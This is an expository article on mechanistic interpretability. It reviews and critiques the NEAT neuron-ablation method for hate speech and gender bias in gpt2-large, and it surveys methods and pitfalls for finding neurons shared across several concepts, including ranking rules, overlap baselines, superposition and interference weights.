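# Multi-concept analysis and dynamic neuron control in large language models

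## What single-concept ablation shows and leaves open

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token in a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. A small model has nearly two hundred thousand neurons, and a large one has millions. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies how these networks arrive at their outputs, have found neurons that seem tied to a single concept. A concept is any category or property that people can label in text, such as past tense, positive sentiment or hate speech. If a few neurons encode hate speech, switching them off should make the model worse at hate speech without affecting anything else. Switching a neuron off to see what changes is called ablation, and researchers use it partly because it needs no retraining and is reversible.

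Most of this work studies one concept at a time. A developer would usually want to handle several, for instance to reduce both hate speech and gender stereotyping in the same model, and to apply the changes only where a text calls for them. *NEAT* (Kavuri, Shroff and Mishra, 2025) introduced a method for finding the neurons behind one concept that takes little compute, and left multiple concepts to future work. Its experiments are small and easy to follow, and the same difficulties appear in more elaborate work.

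### What there is to switch off

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, its embedding, and passes that vector through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this process as a running total called the residual stream. At any depth, the stream is the original embedding plus everything the earlier layers have added. Each layer contains an attention block, which moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward block, which works on each position separately. Both blocks read the stream and add their results to it. After the last layer, an output matrix converts the stream into one score per token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

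In gpt2-large, the 2019 OpenAI model that Kavuri and colleagues used, the residual stream has 1,280 dimensions. Each of the 36 layers has 5,120 feed-forward neurons, so 184,320 neurons write into those 1,280 dimensions, and their output directions can't all be orthogonal.

A feed-forward neuron has a set of input weights $k_j$ and an output vector $v_j$, both fixed after training. If $x$ is the residual stream as it enters the block, the block adds

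$$F(x)=\sum_j m_j v_j, \qquad m_j=\sigma(k_j\cdot x),$$

where $\sigma$ is a simple non-linear function and $m_j$, the activation, is a single number. Only the activation varies from text to text. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, found that the output vectors often encode concepts people can recognise, and that adding them to the stream promotes those concepts in the model's predictions.

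In *Understanding and Mitigating Gender Bias in LLMs via Interpretable Neuron Editing*, Yu and Ananiadou (2025) multiplied the output vector of neuron 3114 in layer 20 of Llama-7B by the output matrix. When its activation is positive, the tokens whose scores it raises most include "herself", "mother" and "woman", and those it lowers most include "himself", "son" and "male". Its activation is 1.09 after "The nurse is a" and −0.03 after "The guard is a", where the negative sign reverses the effect and very slightly favours "man".

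Zero ablation sets $m_j$ or, equivalently, $v_j$ to zero, which adds $-m_j v_j$ to the stream. As *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out, there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value. If a neuron's activation stays around 3 on all text, it supplies a constant to later layers, and zeroing it removes that constant along with whatever the neuron had to do with the concept. Mean ablation avoids this particular problem by replacing the neuron's activation with its average over some set of texts.

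Instead of removing a neuron's contribution, one can add a steering vector $v$ to the model's state $x$. The new state is $x+\alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual way to compute $v$, which is to average the model's states over texts that show the concept and subtract the average over texts that don't. The subtraction cancels whatever the two sets have in common, such as being in English.

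Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several distinct concepts. The standard explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by representing them with overlapping patterns of neurons. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network trained to separate these patterns. It rewrites the model's activations as a combination of a few active units, called SAE features, each meant to represent one concept. An SAE typically has 16 to 128 times as many units as the residual stream has dimensions. Each layer needs its own SAE, which takes substantial compute, and the reconstruction is never exact. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) argues for trying plain neurons first, because recent studies have rarely included them as a baseline and it is therefore unknown how much SAEs improve on them. However, Zhang and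 colleagues warn that ablating a polysemantic unit can cause side effects far from its target.

### From 2,000 sentences to ten neurons

NEAT works on plain neurons. For hate speech, Kavuri and colleagues took 2,000 sentences labelled hateful from a dataset of annotated Wikipedia comments and ran each through gpt2-large. They averaged the last layer's states over the tokens of each sentence, then over all the sentences, to get a single vector of 1,280 numbers, which they call the concept vector. It resembles a steering vector, but they did not subtract an average over harmless comments, so it also contains whatever hateful comments share with Wikipedia comments in general.

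Next they fed the concept vector back into the model as an input embedding, as if it were a token. This is an odd use of a last-layer state, which the model normally uses to predict the next token. It is less odd in GPT-2 than in some other models, because GPT-2 by default uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to score them at the output, according to the documentation for Hugging Face's software library, which many researchers use to run the model. Its input and output vectors therefore share a coordinate system, at least roughly. The concept vector was the only input, so the attention blocks had no surrounding words to draw on.

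The scoring comes next. At each layer, Kavuri and colleagues computed the feed-forward result with neuron $j$ in place and again with it zeroed. They sent both versions directly to the final normalisation step and the output matrix, skipping all the layers in between. Having drawn up a list $T$ of words that represent the concept, they gave the neuron the score

$$E_j=\sum_{t\in T}\left|\log p_{\text{without } j}(t)-\log p_{\text{with } j}(t)\right|.$$

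The neurons with the highest scores are the concept neurons. For hate speech they kept the top ten.

Skipping the later layers reduces the compute needed for the score, but the score then measures only a neuron's direct effect on the output. *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (Yu and Ananiadou, 2023) reports that the neurons that directly affect the answer are in deep layers and are partly activated by "query neurons" in shallower ones. NEAT would not count the effect a query neuron for hate speech has through the deeper neurons it activates. Using the absolute value is another limitation, because a neuron that suppresses slurs can rank as high as one that promotes them.

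A more serious weakness lies in the softmax. The log-probability of a token is its own score minus a term that depends on the scores of the whole vocabulary:

$$\log p(t)=z_t-\log\sum_u e^{z_u}.$$

The second term is the same for every $t$. If a neuron only raises the score of the comma, removing it changes this shared term and so shifts the log-probability of every hate word by the same amount. Summed over the $K$ words on the list, the neuron's effect is $K$ times that shift. A neuron with a large effect on everything can therefore outrank one with a modest effect on hate words alone.

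In return, scoring neurons on a concept vector is faster. With $n$ neurons and $m$ examples, scoring every neuron on every example takes on the order of $n\times m$ evaluations, or about 369 million for gpt2-large and 2,000 sentences. Scoring every neuron once on the concept vector takes 184,320, plus 2,000 ordinary runs to build the vector. Kavuri and colleagues describe this as reducing forward passes from $O(n\times m)$ to $O(n)$, though each evaluation skips from one layer straight to the output. The per-sentence method of Yu and Ananiadou, which they compare theirs with, was also designed to avoid a full run per neuron. Using the concept vector still reduces the number of evaluations by a factor of $m$, which would matter more with many concepts.

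For gender they changed the score. They built one concept vector from 2,000 biographical sentences about stereotypically male professions and another from 2,000 about stereotypically female ones, having sorted the professions by hand. They also drew up two word lists, $T_M$ ("he", "father", "king") and $T_F$ ("she", "mother", "queen"). A neuron's male score is then

$$E^{M}_j=\sum_{t\in T_M}\left|\Delta\log p(t)\right|-\sum_{t\in T_F}\left|\Delta\log p(t)\right|,$$

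where $\Delta\log p(t)$ is the change on removing the neuron. The female score swaps the lists and uses the female vector. The comma neuron now scores about zero, provided the lists are equally long, because it moves both by the same amount. So does a neuron like number 3114 in Llama-7B, if it pushes "she" words up about as hard as it pushes "he" words down. The contrast thus protects against neurons that affect everything, and in exchange it passes over neurons that encode gender as a single axis. The hate speech score has no such protection.

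### Ten neurons and ten hateful sentences

To test the ten hate neurons, Kavuri and colleagues switched them off, ran gpt2-large on ten of the 2,000 sentences, and recorded the probability it gave to each sentence's true last token. The probabilities averaged $5.28\times10^{-6}$ and ranged from $3.4\times10^{-6}$ to $9.6\times10^{-6}$. The correct token ranked between about 10,600th and 19,000th in the vocabulary.

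They give no figure for the intact model, but one of their comparison methods allows a fair estimate. Switching off the ten neurons with the longest output vectors left the average probability at 0.987, and when Yu and Ananiadou ablated neurons chosen by the same criterion in the same model, the probability of the correct answer stayed at 7.1%. So the intact model was probably close to certain of these last tokens. That is a little strange for a test of hate speech, since the preceding words nearly determine any token the model can predict with 99% confidence. The token may be a slur or the second half of a common word, but the reader can't tell which because the authors reasonably left the sentences out of the paper on ethical grounds.

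NEAT's lead over the per-sentence method is also smaller than it looks. The per-sentence method left an average probability of 0.100, against a few millionths for NEAT, and Kavuri and colleagues stress this difference of orders of magnitude. The average log-probabilities are much closer, at −10.9 for the per-sentence method and −12.2 for NEAT. The simplest explanation for both results is that the per-sentence method barely changed the probability for one sentence in ten and reduced it about as much as NEAT did for the other nine. In a separate check, ten neurons selected on one sentence also worked on a different sentence, cutting its probability to $5.5\times10^{-7}$, lower than anything NEAT achieved.

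After NEAT's ablation, the correct token gets roughly a quarter of the probability it would have under a uniform distribution over GPT-2's 50,257 tokens, which is about $2\times10^{-5}$. Before ablation, the model gave these tokens probabilities near 1. Afterwards, all ten fell into the same narrow band whatever the sentence was, as would be expected if the output had largely stopped depending on the input. The low probabilities alone do not prove that the model has broken, because a healthy model also gives most tokens far less than an even share.

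Switching off a few neurons can disable an entire model. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) searched for units with this effect and needed only three in a 70-billion-parameter model. With those off, the probability of "Paris" as the capital of France was 0.000005, almost exactly NEAT's figure, although the three units are not specific to Paris. (Qin and colleagues count units more broadly than NEAT does, so the numbers of units are only roughly comparable.) Yu and Ananiadou's gender study found a similar effect. Their search for neurons behind "nurse" and "guard" also turned up neurons in the earliest layers of Llama-7B that were not specific to gender. Switching off two of these cut accuracy in reading comprehension from 63.5% to 31.5% and in arithmetic from 51.9% to 7.5%, and the model now gave 1 as the answer to 3+5.

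In an earlier study of gpt2-large itself, Yu and Ananiadou switched off the ten neurons that contributed most to the answer in each of 1,350 factual sentences. The answer's average probability fell from 7.1% to 3.4%. Halving is a plausible effect for ten well-chosen neurons out of 184,320, but a fall from near certainty to a few millionths looks more like the breakdowns that Qin and colleagues caused deliberately.

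Testing the ablated model on a few harmless sentences would have done much to settle the question, because if the ten neurons carry hate speech, the model should still finish a sentence about the weather without them. Kavuri and colleagues report no such test for hate speech and no ablation of ten random neurons, and they took their test sentences from the same 2,000 that had produced the concept vector. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) requires an effect that exceeds matched controls on held-out data for a causal reading. The hate speech result doesn't meet that standard, and given how the score treats neurons that affect everything, general damage explains the result at least as well as the removal of a concept.

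### Men, women and a forced choice

The gender test is better evidence. It uses short biographies labelled with the person's gender. After each one, Kavuri and colleagues separately added up the probabilities the model gave to masculine and feminine next tokens, and took the gender with the larger total as the model's answer.

| Neurons switched off | Correct on men | Correct on women |
|---|---|---|
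| None | 98.4% | 95.1% |
| 1 male | 69.2% | 98.6% |
| 3 male | 11.9% | 99.1% |
| 11 male | 5.0% | 99.2% |
| 1 female | 97.6% | 13.9% |
| 3 female | 96.2% | 4.3% |
| 11 female | 96.5% | 2.9% |

Ablating one neuron in 184,320 lowers accuracy on women from 95% to 14%. More importantly, ablating the male and female sets shifts the model's choices in opposite directions. A broken model might also favour "he" or "she", but there would be no reason for its preference to match the one predicted from the ablated neurons. The neurons selected by the contrast score evidently have a specific effect on the choice between masculine and feminine words.

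It is harder to tell how specific the effect is, because the test allows only two answers. Any push away from "male" is a push towards "female", so the rise in accuracy on women from 95.1% to 99.2% does not show that the model recognises women better. It labels nearly everyone a woman, including 95% of the men. The table also doesn't show how the underlying probabilities changed. Suppose the total probability of the masculine words fell from 0.3 to 0.001, while that of the feminine words fell from 0.01 to 0.002. The feminine words would have lost four-fifths of their probability, but the test would still count the answer as "female".

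The table shows one small sign of spillover. Turning off the female neurons lowered accuracy on men from 98.4% to 96.5%, whereas a plain shift towards "he" should have raised it. The numbers also call for some caution, because Kavuri and colleagues describe a sample of 400 biographies, yet some of their accuracies differ by 0.0002, which would require about 5,000 biographies of one gender.

In an appendix, the authors report a variant in which they grouped neurons by activation and switched off whole clusters. Accuracy fell for both genders, down to an average of 13% in the most extreme setting. A model that ignores the biography averages 50% under the two-answer rule, so 13% would mean getting people's gender systematically backwards. Either the scoring was different there or something went wrong, so these figures are weak evidence. The authors still offer a useful interpretation, which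 is that the neurons both store gender bias and link gender to the pronouns in the text. If that also holds for the eleven male neurons, switching them off makes gpt2-large call men "she" rather than making it less biased.

Their last experiment measures bias more directly, with 561 pairs of sentences from IndiBias, a dataset of stereotypes in the Indian context. The intact model preferred the stereotypical sentence in 61.3% of pairs. This fell to 50.3% with eleven male neurons off and 50.1% with eleven female neurons off. An unbiased model would score 50%, which Kavuri and colleagues treat as the ideal, but so would a model that chose at random. Turning off either set of neurons brought the score to about 50%, even though the two sets have opposite effects on the biographies. Each set may carry part of the stereotype, or turning off either one may impair the model's judgement of these sentences.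 Testing whether the model could still rank sentence pairs unrelated to gender would have distinguished between these explanations.

### The list of future work

Kavuri and colleagues end with one line proposing future work on "multi-concept analysis, dynamic neuron control, and integration with model editing". They don't elaborate, and the first two are harder than they sound.

When two concepts form a natural pair, one can subtract one word list from the other. Once hate speech, sentiment and past tense are added, it is no longer obvious what to subtract from what, or how to treat a neuron that ranks high on several lists. Scoring neurons one at a time also misses those that matter only in combination. Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021), in *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, note that finding such groups by ablation requires trying every combination. Gpt2-large has about 17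 billion possible pairs of neurons, before counting larger groups.

Dynamic control uses the model's activations as it runs to choose which neurons to change, when, and by how much. NEAT chooses the neurons once and keeps them off for every token of every text. Even so, the size of the change depends on the sentence. The gender neuron in Llama-7B has an activation of 1.09 after "nurse" and −0.03 after "guard", so setting it to zero makes a large change after "nurse" and almost none after "guard".

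Anyone following this line will also meet interference between concepts, which it does not mention. An intervention aimed at one concept may change another (an off-target effect), and two interventions made together may do more or less than the sum of their separate effects (an interaction). The model that Qin and colleagues broke is an extreme example of interaction among single units. "Paris" kept a probability of 0.74 with one unit off and 0.46, still in first place, with two off, but fell to 0.000005 with three off. Kavuri and colleagues once switched off a male and a female neuron together, but they never checked whether removing the hate neurons changes how the model handles gender, or the other way round.

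## Finding the neurons for several concepts

A ranked list of neurons is enough to plan an ablation for a single concept, since one can switch off the top ten and see what changes. When the same model has to handle hate speech, gender and past tense, one also needs to know what each of those ten neurons contributes to the other two concepts. Separate lists of top neurons don't show this. A neuron that ranks third for hate speech and 400th for gender appears only on the hate speech list, but switching it off also removes whatever it did for gender. Analyzing several concepts therefore calls for a table with a row for every neuron and a column for every concept.

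### Two concepts on two neurons

Take a layer with just two neurons. A concept need not correspond to either of them, because the model can represent it as a pattern of activation across both. Let concept A be the pattern (0.8, 0.6) and concept B the pattern (0.6, −0.8). Later layers can read how strongly a concept is present by taking the dot product of the activations with its pattern. When a text contains A alone, the activations are (0.8, 0.6), and the readouts are

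$$A:\;0.8\times0.8+0.6\times0.6=1,\qquad B:\;0.8\times0.6-0.6\times0.8=0.$$

The patterns are orthogonal, so A's activity does not affect any readout of B. Switching off neuron 1 sets the first activation to zero.

| Concepts in the text | A before | A after | B before | B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 1 | 0.36 | 0 | −0.48 |
| B only | 0 | −0.48 | 1 | 0.64 |
| Both | 1 | −0.12 | 1 | 0.16 |

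The ablation removes 64% of A and 36% of B. It also breaks the orthogonality, so A's activity now contributes −0.48 to the reading for B. In a text that contains both concepts, these two effects together reduce B by 84%. Whether A's activity lowers or raises B depends on the signs in the patterns. If B's pattern were (−0.6, 0.8), the same ablation would raise B to 1.12 in a text with both concepts.

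Ranked lists would not have revealed this problem. Neuron 1 has the largest weight in A's pattern and neuron 2 has the largest in B's, so two lists of one neuron each would share no neurons.

Subtracting A's whole pattern from the activations, instead of zeroing a neuron, would remove A and leave B unchanged. The problem in this example arises only because the patterns don't line up with the neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes this from superposition, which requires more features than dimensions. Adding a third concept C with the pattern (1, 0) makes the example a case of superposition. Subtracting A's pattern now also removes 64% of C. No linear edit can remove A and leave B and C unchanged, because B and C together span the plane, so a linear edit that doesn't change either of them doesn't change A.

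Networks can represent more features than they have dimensions when the features are rare, despite the interference this causes. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network represented only the two most important. It represented four when each feature was absent 80% of the time, and all five, arranged as a pentagon, when each was absent 90% of the time. Rare features seldom occur together, so they seldom interfere, and a non-linear function can filter out small amounts of interference. High-dimensional spaces also have room for far more features, because the number of nearly orthogonal directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

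There is still some reason to expect concepts to line up with feed-forward neurons, because the non-linear function acts on each neuron separately. This makes the neurons' axes special, and training is more likely to align concepts with them. The residual stream has no special axes, because one could rotate it and adjust the surrounding weights to match without changing the model's behavior. Elhage and colleagues reserve the word "neuron" for components with special axes. Several studies of multiple concepts nevertheless use it for a component of the residual stream or of an attention head's output, so their overlap figures are not directly comparable with those for feed-forward neurons.

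### Labels that vary independently

Filling in the table starts with choosing the concepts and collecting texts labelled for all of them. NEAT's hateful comments, for example, had no labels for gender or tense. If two labels tend to occur together, the search will assign neurons to the wrong concept. Suppose 90% of the hateful comments in a dataset are negative in sentiment, compared with 30% of the harmless ones, and a neuron has activation 1 on negative text and 0 on everything else. Its average activation is 0.6 higher on hateful comments, so it will look like a hate speech neuron although it responds only to sentiment.

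The remedy is to use equal numbers of all four combinations: hateful and negative, hateful and positive, harmless and negative, and harmless and positive. The neuron's average is then the same with and without hate speech. This gets harder with every added concept, since ten yes-or-no labels have 1,024 combinations and some rarely occur in natural text. NEAT's gender experiment had a similar problem because its sentences mixed gender with occupation.

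When natural text lacks a combination, researchers can generate it. Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, generated Python prompts for the 1.5-billion-parameter model OpenCoder. For a concept such as the for loop, one set of prompts contains real loops. The other has the word "for" in a comment, string or variable name, with the same mix of other constructs around it. Subtracting a neuron's average on the second set from its average on the first isolates its response to the loop itself. Wilam then divides this difference by the neuron's usual spread on ordinary code, measured at similar positions in the prompt. A score of 2 means that the neuron's average is higher for real loops than for the bare word by twice its usual spread.

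The surrounding code affected the scores considerably. Wilam drew every set of prompts twice to measure how much the scores change by chance. Re-weighting the prompts to a different mix of surrounding code moved the scores by a median of 2.34 times the distance between the two draws. This kind of control is unusually easy in Python because its grammar defines exactly what a for loop is. It is harder for a concept like hate speech, which has no such grammar, and generated sentences may differ from real ones in ways that the labels don't record.

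### Which neurons count as the concept's own

Researchers with labelled data commonly rank neurons in one of four ways. The simplest is to rank them by their average activation on texts that contain the concept. A second is to train a probe, a linear classifier that predicts the concept from the activations, and rank neurons by the size of their weights in it. A third is to take the difference between a neuron's mean activation on texts with the concept and on texts without it. The fourth is to measure a neuron's causal effect by changing it and recording how the output changes, as NEAT approximately does.

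Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) compared the first three rules on GPT-2 in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, using a dataset of texts labelled with six emotions. A neuron here is one component of a layer's hidden state. For each emotion, they zeroed the 30% of neurons ranked highest by each rule, then measured the drop in accuracy on that emotion and the average drop on the other five. The results below are averages over the six emotions.

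| Ranking rule | Accuracy lost on the target | Accuracy lost on the others |
|---|---|---|
| Largest activation | 73 points | 12 points |
| Difference of means | 48 points | 8 points |
| Probe weights | 12 points | 7 points |

Haider and colleagues chose largest activation for the rest of their work because it lowered accuracy on the target emotion the most and affected the other emotions about as much as the alternatives did. Its ratio of target effect to side effects was barely higher than that of difference of means, at roughly six to one for both, but its results were more consistent. Difference of means lowered accuracy on one emotion by 82 points and raised it on another by 4.5. Part of the advantage of largest activation may have little to do with emotion, since zeroing the largest numbers in a vector removes the most from it whatever they represent. Testing a control set of neurons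 with equally large activations, chosen without regard to emotion, would show how much of the advantage comes from size alone.

Redundancy plausibly explains the poor result for probes. If ten neurons carry the same signal, a classifier needs only one of them, and ablating that one leaves the other nine intact. The penalty used to train a probe also affects how it divides its weights among neurons. Sajjad and colleagues explain that an L1 penalty, on the sum of the absolute weights, favours a few specialised neurons, while an L2 penalty, on the sum of their squares, spreads the weight over groups of correlated ones. Two researchers with the same model and data can therefore get different lists of neurons by using different penalties.

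Other rules use the whole ranking of texts instead of averages. *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026) sorts all texts by a neuron's activation and measures how consistently those with the concept rank above the rest. Texts about every other concept count as negatives, so a neuron that responds to two concepts gets a lower score. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), which looks for emotion neurons in a model that handles both images and text, combines several rules. One is a difference of means divided by the spread, and another counts how often a neuron is among the most active in its layer. It averages a neuron's rank across the rules, using the worst possible rank for any rule that left the neuron out. This makes the result less dependent on any single rule, but a neuron can do well under all of these rules without affecting the output.

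For several concepts, the obvious compromise is to shortlist neurons using a contrast that takes little compute, then measure causal effects only for those neurons. With 500 shortlisted neurons and ten concepts, this means running 500 ablated versions of the model on ten sets of test texts, which is feasible for a small model. It would also measure every shortlisted neuron's effect on every concept, whereas separate lists for each concept leave some of these effects unmeasured.

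### Neurons that matter only together

All of these rules except the probe score neurons one at a time. If two neurons carry the same signal, removing either one alone changes nothing, and a causal score will rate both as useless. Testing every group is out of reach, because gpt2-large has about $10^{15}$ groups of three feed-forward neurons and $10^{46}$ groups of ten. Sajjad and colleagues describe the problem as NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves it efficiently in general, and list four shortcuts:

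- Leave-one-out scoring removes each neuron in turn and adds up the effects, which misses redundant neurons altogether.
- Beam search builds groups step by step, keeping the few best groups of each size and trying every possible addition. Growing groups of ten in gpt2-large while keeping the best ten at each step would take about 17 million evaluations. It can still miss a pair whose members both look unpromising alone.
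- A learned mask replaces the on-or-off choice with adjustable numbers, so that ordinary gradient-based training can search for the group.
- Clustering puts neurons with similar activations together and ablates each cluster as a unit. NEAT's appendix used a variant of this.

Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026) describe the most developed search of this kind in *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, though they look for neurons that induce a behaviour when changed, not ones that remove it when ablated. Their neurons are components of attention-head outputs, and each of the three models they tested has between about 70,000 and 147,000 of them. They used 12 simple tasks, such as translating a word into French or picking the fruit from a list. For each task, they compared prompts containing ten worked examples with prompts containing none, and recorded the average difference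 in every neuron's activation.

The search then asks which of these differences to add to the model when it gets no examples. It first estimates each neuron's effect as

$$\text{effect}_j\approx\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_j}\,\delta_j,$$

where $\delta_j$ is the average difference in activation and the derivative is the rate at which the correct answer's score $z$ changes with the activation $a_j$. A single backward pass through the model gives this rate for all neurons at once. The 64 neurons with the highest estimates, say, form the starting set. An optimiser then adjusts the strengths and swaps neurons in and out for up to 50 steps, never using more than 64, and repeats the search from ten starting points.

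Repeating the steps is worthwhile because each new estimate includes the changes already made. Ernst and colleagues illustrate this with a model whose output is the product of two neurons that both copy an earlier one. If the earlier neuron is at 1, the output is 1. Adding 1 to the earlier neuron raises the output to 4, and adding 1 to just one of the copies raises it to 2. Making both changes gives 3 × 2 = 6, an increase of 5, while the separate increases sum to 4. An estimate made before either change cannot include the extra 1.

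Without worked examples or intervention, the models' average accuracy was between 1% and 28%, depending on the model and the type of task. Intervening on 64 neurons from the full search raised it to between 86% and 98%, while using the 64 neurons with the highest first estimates raised it to only 53% to 74%. Some of this gap may come from tuning, because the full search sets a separate strength for each neuron and the simpler version uses one strength for all. But the two versions chose substantially different neurons, as one would expect if interactions matter.

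A set found this way is sufficient to produce the behaviour, but the model may use other neurons when it performs the task by itself. The search also optimises only for its target. To find neurons that change one concept without affecting nine others, it would have to penalise effects on all nine at every step. Ernst and colleagues did not attempt this.

### How much overlap is a lot

Once each concept has its set of neurons, the usual next step is to count how many they share. If $S_A$ and $S_B$ are the top $k$ neurons for two concepts, the overlap is

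$$O=\frac{|S_A\cap S_B|}{k}.$$

The overlap between two concepts' neurons means little without the overlap expected by chance. If each concept takes a random 30% of all neurons, on average 30% of one set falls in the other, and if each takes 5%, the expected overlap is 5%. For two random lists of ten neurons in gpt2-large, the chance of sharing even one is about 1 in 1,800, so a single neuron common to NEAT's hate list and another concept's list would be remarkable.

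Haider and colleagues selected the 30% of GPT-2 neurons with the largest activations on positive film reviews, did the same for negative reviews, and found that the two sets overlapped by more than 60%. That is twice the chance level, and they take it as evidence that important neurons are highly polysemantic. A simpler explanation is that the ranking rule selects neurons with large activations on all English text. These would rank near the top for both kinds of review even if they didn't encode sentiment.

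With two classes, the ranking rule can determine the overlap in advance. If neurons are ranked by their mean activation on positive reviews minus their mean on negative ones, the top 30% for "positive" are the bottom 30% for "negative", so the overlap is zero. If they are ranked by the absolute value of that difference, the two lists are identical. The same activations can therefore give an overlap of 0%, 100% or something over 60%, depending on the rule. An overlap figure is informative only when compared with others obtained with the same rule.

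The chance level can also be too low when a method picks most of its neurons from a few layers, because two such sets will share more neurons than random draws from the whole model would. To correct for this in ablation tests, Nordfors (2026), in *Archetypal contexts in the neurons of language models*, draws random comparison sets with at least as many neurons in every layer. Wilam adds a ceiling, the overlap between two sets found for the same concept from fresh prompts. If a repeat search for the for loop recovers only 70% of the original neurons, a 60% overlap with the while loop means the two are nearly indistinguishable. Wilam also runs the same prompts through an untrained copy of the network to show what the prompts and the architecture produce without any learning.

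Even the same concept can have largely different neurons in different languages. *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* (2025) took the top 500 neurons for a concept in each of several languages and found that any two languages shared about a sixth of them. That overlap would be far above chance in a model the size of gpt2-large, where 500 neurons are 0.27% of the total. Still, a list made from English text may miss most of the concept's top neurons in another language.

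### Related concepts and the middle layers

If overlap is meaningful, related concepts should share more neurons than unrelated ones. In *Query-Adaptive Neuron Steering for LLMs*, Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured overlap among 14 academic subjects in Qwen2.5-3B, a 36-layer model, as groundwork for a system that adjusts neurons for each question. They ran exam questions from each subject through the model and recorded feed-forward neuron activations at the last token of the prompt. For each subject, they kept the 500 neurons with the highest average activation in each layer. Each layer has about 11,000 neurons, so two random sets of 500 would share about 4.5% of their neurons on average.

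At layer 5, nearly all pairs of subjects overlapped heavily. At layers 15 and 25, the subjects formed clusters, most clearly at layer 25, with related subjects sharing many neurons and dissimilar ones far fewer. By layer 35, the overlap had risen again and the clusters had faded. The test format may account for part of this late overlap. All the questions are multiple choice, so at the last token the model is about to give the same form of answer for every subject, and neurons that prepare the answer would be among the most active in the final layers. The format is a weaker explanation for the clusters at layers 15 and 25, because it is the same for related and unrelated subjects.

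Nordfors reports a compatible arrangement in Qwen3.8-27B. Neurons for particular languages are strongest in the outermost layers, those for topics lie further in, and those for abstract patterns, such as a tipping point, are in the middle. Most neurons contribute to several patterns, topics and languages. The neuron sets are public but the method for finding them is not, so readers cannot tell how much the arrangement depends on the selection rule. Both results suggest searching for semantic concepts in the middle layers first, and comparing overlap layer by layer instead of pooling all layers.

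Ernst and colleagues studied overlap on a larger scale, in Gemma-2-9B. They took concepts from AxBench, a benchmark for steering models towards concepts given as short descriptions, such as "references to food items and catering options". For each concept, they searched for a set of 256 neurons using 72 responses that GPT-4o-mini had written to include the concept and 72 ordinary model outputs without it. They kept the 150 text concepts for which the intervention worked, as judged by another language model that rated responses on the concept's presence, fluency and adherence to the instruction.

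The sets have a large common core of 81 neurons, each of which appears in more than 80% of the sets. Two sets therefore share at least 52 of their 256 neurons on average. Random sets would share 0.4, or about 0.6 if drawn only from the last two-thirds of the layers, where nearly all the selected neurons lie. Ernst and colleagues suggest that the core supports general processes for expressing a concept in text. The overlap could also come from GPT-4o-mini's writing style, because GPT-4o-mini wrote the examples with the concept but not the ones without it. Neurons that respond to its style would show a difference for all 150 concepts.

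To see whether related concepts share more than this core, Ernst and colleagues measured each pair's overlap as the number of shared neurons divided by the number in either set, then grouped the concepts by overlap. They found 26 clusters covering 135 concepts, with 15 left over. Many clusters make sense. One consists of references to reports, academic journals, data sets and research findings, and another of expressions of personal struggle, loss and distress. Others are mixed, such as one containing past-tense verbs, real estate, security, city names and hadron physics. They judged relatedness by reading the clusters, but people are good at finding a theme in almost any short list. A stronger test would have independent raters score how related each pair of concepts is, then check whether the scores predict overlap.

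### Why related concepts share neurons

Superposition as Elhage and colleagues first described it suggests that a network should keep its features as far apart as possible, so that they interfere little. Related concepts that cluster together don't fit that picture well. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, propose an explanation based on correlations in the training text. They trained a small network to compress a list of which of 10,000 common words occur in a passage of Wikipedia, and then to reconstruct the list. Each word $i$ has a direction $w_i$, and the network reconstructs it as

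$$\hat f_i=\text{ReLU}\Big(\lVert w_i\rVert^2 f_i+\sum_{j\neq i}(w_i\cdot w_j)\,f_j+b_i\Big),$$

where $f_i$ is 1 if the word is present and 0 otherwise, $b_i$ is a constant, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. The sum is the interference from other words. If words occurred independently, it would be noise. In real text, "December" makes "Christmas" more likely, so the network can give the two words similar directions and let "December" help reconstruct "Christmas". The months end up in a circle, in calendar order, and when all of them are present their contributions to "Christmas" nearly cancel.

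Some words need this help. The network reconstructs "Beatles" poorly when it appears alone, but much better in real passages, which tend to include the band members' surnames. The context improved the reconstruction in 81% of the passages that contain the word. In such a network, suppressing "December" would weaken "Christmas" even with a perfect method for finding the right direction, because the network uses "December" as evidence for "Christmas".

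Balancing the labels stops a researcher from mistaking a sentiment neuron for a hate speech neuron, but a model trained on text in which hate speech and negative sentiment occur together may still benefit from representing them with similar patterns. Any overlap that remains after balancing is more likely to come from the model than from the labels. Prieto and colleagues studied directions in a deliberately simple network, not neurons in a language model. They found that sharing is strongest when the network has few dimensions relative to the number of words or when training penalises large weights, but they do not have a general account of when a network will share directions.

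Superposition also affects the connections between concepts. When features share dimensions, so do the weights that link them, which can create links that serve no purpose. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call these interference weights and demonstrate them in toy networks in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, an informal note whose claims they ask readers to treat with low confidence. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) found them in a real but very small transformer with one layer and 2.9 million parameters.

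Turner and colleagues' clearest example is the token "IN", as in a word spelled in capitals. Its strongest direct next-token link is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Other parts of the model outweigh this link, so it has roughly a thousandth of the effect of the most influential links from the same token, and that small effect makes predictions worse. Removing the 70% of links with the least effect raised the prediction loss, which is about 3.3 nats, by only 0.01.

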